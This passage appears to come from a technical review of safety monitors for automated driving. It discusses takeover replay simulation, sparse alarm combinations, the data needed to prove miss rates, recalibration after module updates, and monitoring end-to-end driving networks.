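The result depends on how the other road users move. The simplest replay makes them follow their recorded paths, so they can't react when the car does something different. For example, a cyclist who swerved because the safety driver braked would swerve in the replay even if the car didn't brake. A behaviour model lets road users react, but they may never make the dangerous move that caused the takeover.

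Zhou and colleagues combine recorded and reactive behavior in one version of their simulation. The road user who caused the takeover follows the recorded path until the takeover, then reacts to the car. A driving policy trained this way passed 82% of test cases with crossing pedestrians or cyclists, compared with 55% for a policy trained on fixed replays. The training methods differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that fixed replays can be misleading.

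Their simulation also gives the policy the positions of other road users directly, so it can't reproduce a detector's failure to notice someone. A replay for takeover monitors would have to include the recorded perception errors or generate new sensor data. An engineer could then run each takeover 100 times with slightly different behaviour and use the share of runs that end in a crash as the label. If 30 runs crashed, the label would be 0.3 instead of "failure". The label would be only as reliable as the behaviour model, but it would reflect the uncertainty about whether a crash would have happened.

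### Most combinations of alarms are rare

Even with perfect labels, a combining model would have few examples of most of the 32 possible alarm combinations from five monitors. Suppose each monitor raises the alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows what to expect in 10,000 separate moments of driving.

| Monitors raising the alarm | Possible combinations | Expected moments | Expected moments per combination |
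|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 7,738 | 7,738 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,036 | 407 |
| 2 | 10 | 214 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The 26 combinations with at least two alarms make up only about 2% of the moments. Real alarms tend to occur together, for example in heavy rain, so some combinations will be more common than this estimate implies, but the model can't learn which ones without data. If the risk also depends on rain, wind and time of day, each with two possible values, the number of combinations rises from 32 to 256.

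Herd and colleagues argue that building and maintaining one Bayesian network for all the dependencies in a car is particularly difficult. Researchers often have to assume the numbers that describe these dependencies. Popov and colleagues used a general rule to set the planner's failure rate after a perception failure, and Schubert and colleagues asked experts. With four quality levels per component, a component that depends on three others needs 64 expert rules. Schubert and colleagues conclude that their approach would be impractical for a large number of scenarios.

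A simpler model assumes that module failures are independent once the situation is known. For five modules in eight situations, it needs only 40 failure probabilities. Herd and colleagues' method can estimate these even when the situation is uncertain. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

The assumption that modules fail independently will sometimes be wrong, so an engineer should test the pairs that matter most. Five modules form only ten pairs, and a simulator can add errors to both modules in a pair at once. These tests would show how dangerous each joint failure is, but not how often it happens on the road.

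### Proof requires many failures

If the finished framework catches about 300 independent failures without a miss, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures. A framework that missed 1% would catch *n* failures in a row with a probability of 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss | Distance needed with no misses |
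|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 10% missed | 29 | 46 | 1.4 million km |
| Fewer than 5% missed | 59 | 93 | 2.8 million km |
| Fewer than 1% missed | 299 | 473 | 14 million km |

The distances use the US average of 47,000 km per disengagement and assume that every disengagement is a real failure. The failures must also be independent and typical of where the car will drive, so 300 recordings from one junction would not be enough. Kuhn tested his fused monitor on about 260 disengagements, and it missed around a tenth of them, so it would fail even the easiest of these tests.

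Individual modules pose the same problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that accurate failure estimates for reliable components require a lot of data. If a module fails once in 1,000 hours, a fleet needs about 300,000 hours of driving to collect 300 failures for testing the module's monitor.

The way a fleet records data can also hide failures that its monitors miss. The car in *Connected Dependability Cage* records a scene when one of its monitors raises an alarm. This finds new training examples efficiently, but it can't show how many failures both monitors missed. A fair test also needs recordings of every takeover and a random sample of ordinary driving.

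False alarms are much easier to measure because safe driving is plentiful. If a monitor raises no false alarm in 300 hours, we can be 95% confident that it raises fewer than one per 100 hours.

The most realistic way to test for missed failures is to run most of the tests in simulation and use the scarce road recordings to check the results. A company could also add the framework to its existing safety checks before proving a 1% miss rate. As long as those checks stay in place and nobody becomes less attentive, a missed failure leaves the car no less safe than it would be without the framework.

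### An update changes what an alarm means

Suppose a detector misses a road user in 5% of frames, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. About 46% of the monitor's alarms are then correct. If an update reduces the detector's misses to 1% of frames, only about 14% of alarms are correct, even if the monitor's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A combining model trained before the update would overestimate the probability that an alarm is correct by a factor of about three. The monitor itself may also get worse, because the detector's remaining errors may differ from those the monitor was trained on.

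*Connected Dependability Cage* retrained the perception network with the recording of the person lying on the ground. When the scene was repeated, the network recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered an emergency stop. This may be the right result if the planner now avoids the person. But the paper tested the update on the same scene used for retraining, so it isn't clear what would happen with another person in a different position.

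Orf and colleagues argue that a modular diagnostic system lets engineers update one part without changing the rest. This works well for a check that messages arrive on time, but less well for learned failure probabilities, because their effect on the drive depends on the other modules.

After an update, engineers should recalibrate each monitor on the new module's errors before they retrain the combination. The search program by Cheng and colleagues could automate some of this, though they have not shown that it can repair a monitor after an update. Engineers can also keep some of their old evidence by giving it less weight. For instance, they could count 1,000 observations of the old detector as 100, so that the estimate starts from the old data but new observations soon outweigh it.

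### End-to-end networks leave fewer modules to monitor

End-to-end networks lack some of the outputs that module monitors check, but the shift to these networks is far from complete. In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that modular systems are widely used in industry and research because they are easier to interpret, and that end-to-end systems are attracting more attention.

Several recent end-to-end networks still produce intermediate outputs. DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, both tested in 2026, output the objects they detect as well as a planned path. SUPER-AD, from 2025, estimates the uncertainty about the car's surroundings. A monitor can compare such outputs with data from other sensors, much as it would in a modular car.

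For an outside researcher, access to a system's outputs may be a bigger obstacle than the design of its network. Wang and Zhou's recordings, which come from cars with equipment based on openpilot, include the estimated positions of lane markings, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the planned acceleration. In about two thirds of the clips, however, the manufacturer's own assistance system was driving, and the recordings don't show which vehicle that system had chosen to follow. A manufacturer can keep the outputs of a modular system private just as easily as those of an end-to-end network.

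An intermediate output is also less useful if the planned path doesn't depend closely on it. In a typical modular car, the planner can react only to objects that perception has passed on, so a missing object is a clear warning sign. An end-to-end network may plan from internal values that its list of objects doesn't fully reflect. This could help explain why DiffusionDrive so often crashed into road users it had detected.

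A combined framework for such a car would therefore rely more on whole-car monitors. Kuhn's three inputs (motion, camera images and planned paths) are still available if the manufacturer shares them. Cheng and colleagues' monitor could also use a network's detected objects and planned path instead of Apollo's messages, but they haven't tested this.

Engineers can restore some of the missing evidence by running a separate detector beside the driving network. In the AutoAgent0 tests, this nearly halved the remaining collisions. Updating the driving network would not change the detector, so engineers could keep the detector's failure probabilities and would only need to remeasure how much each failure matters.
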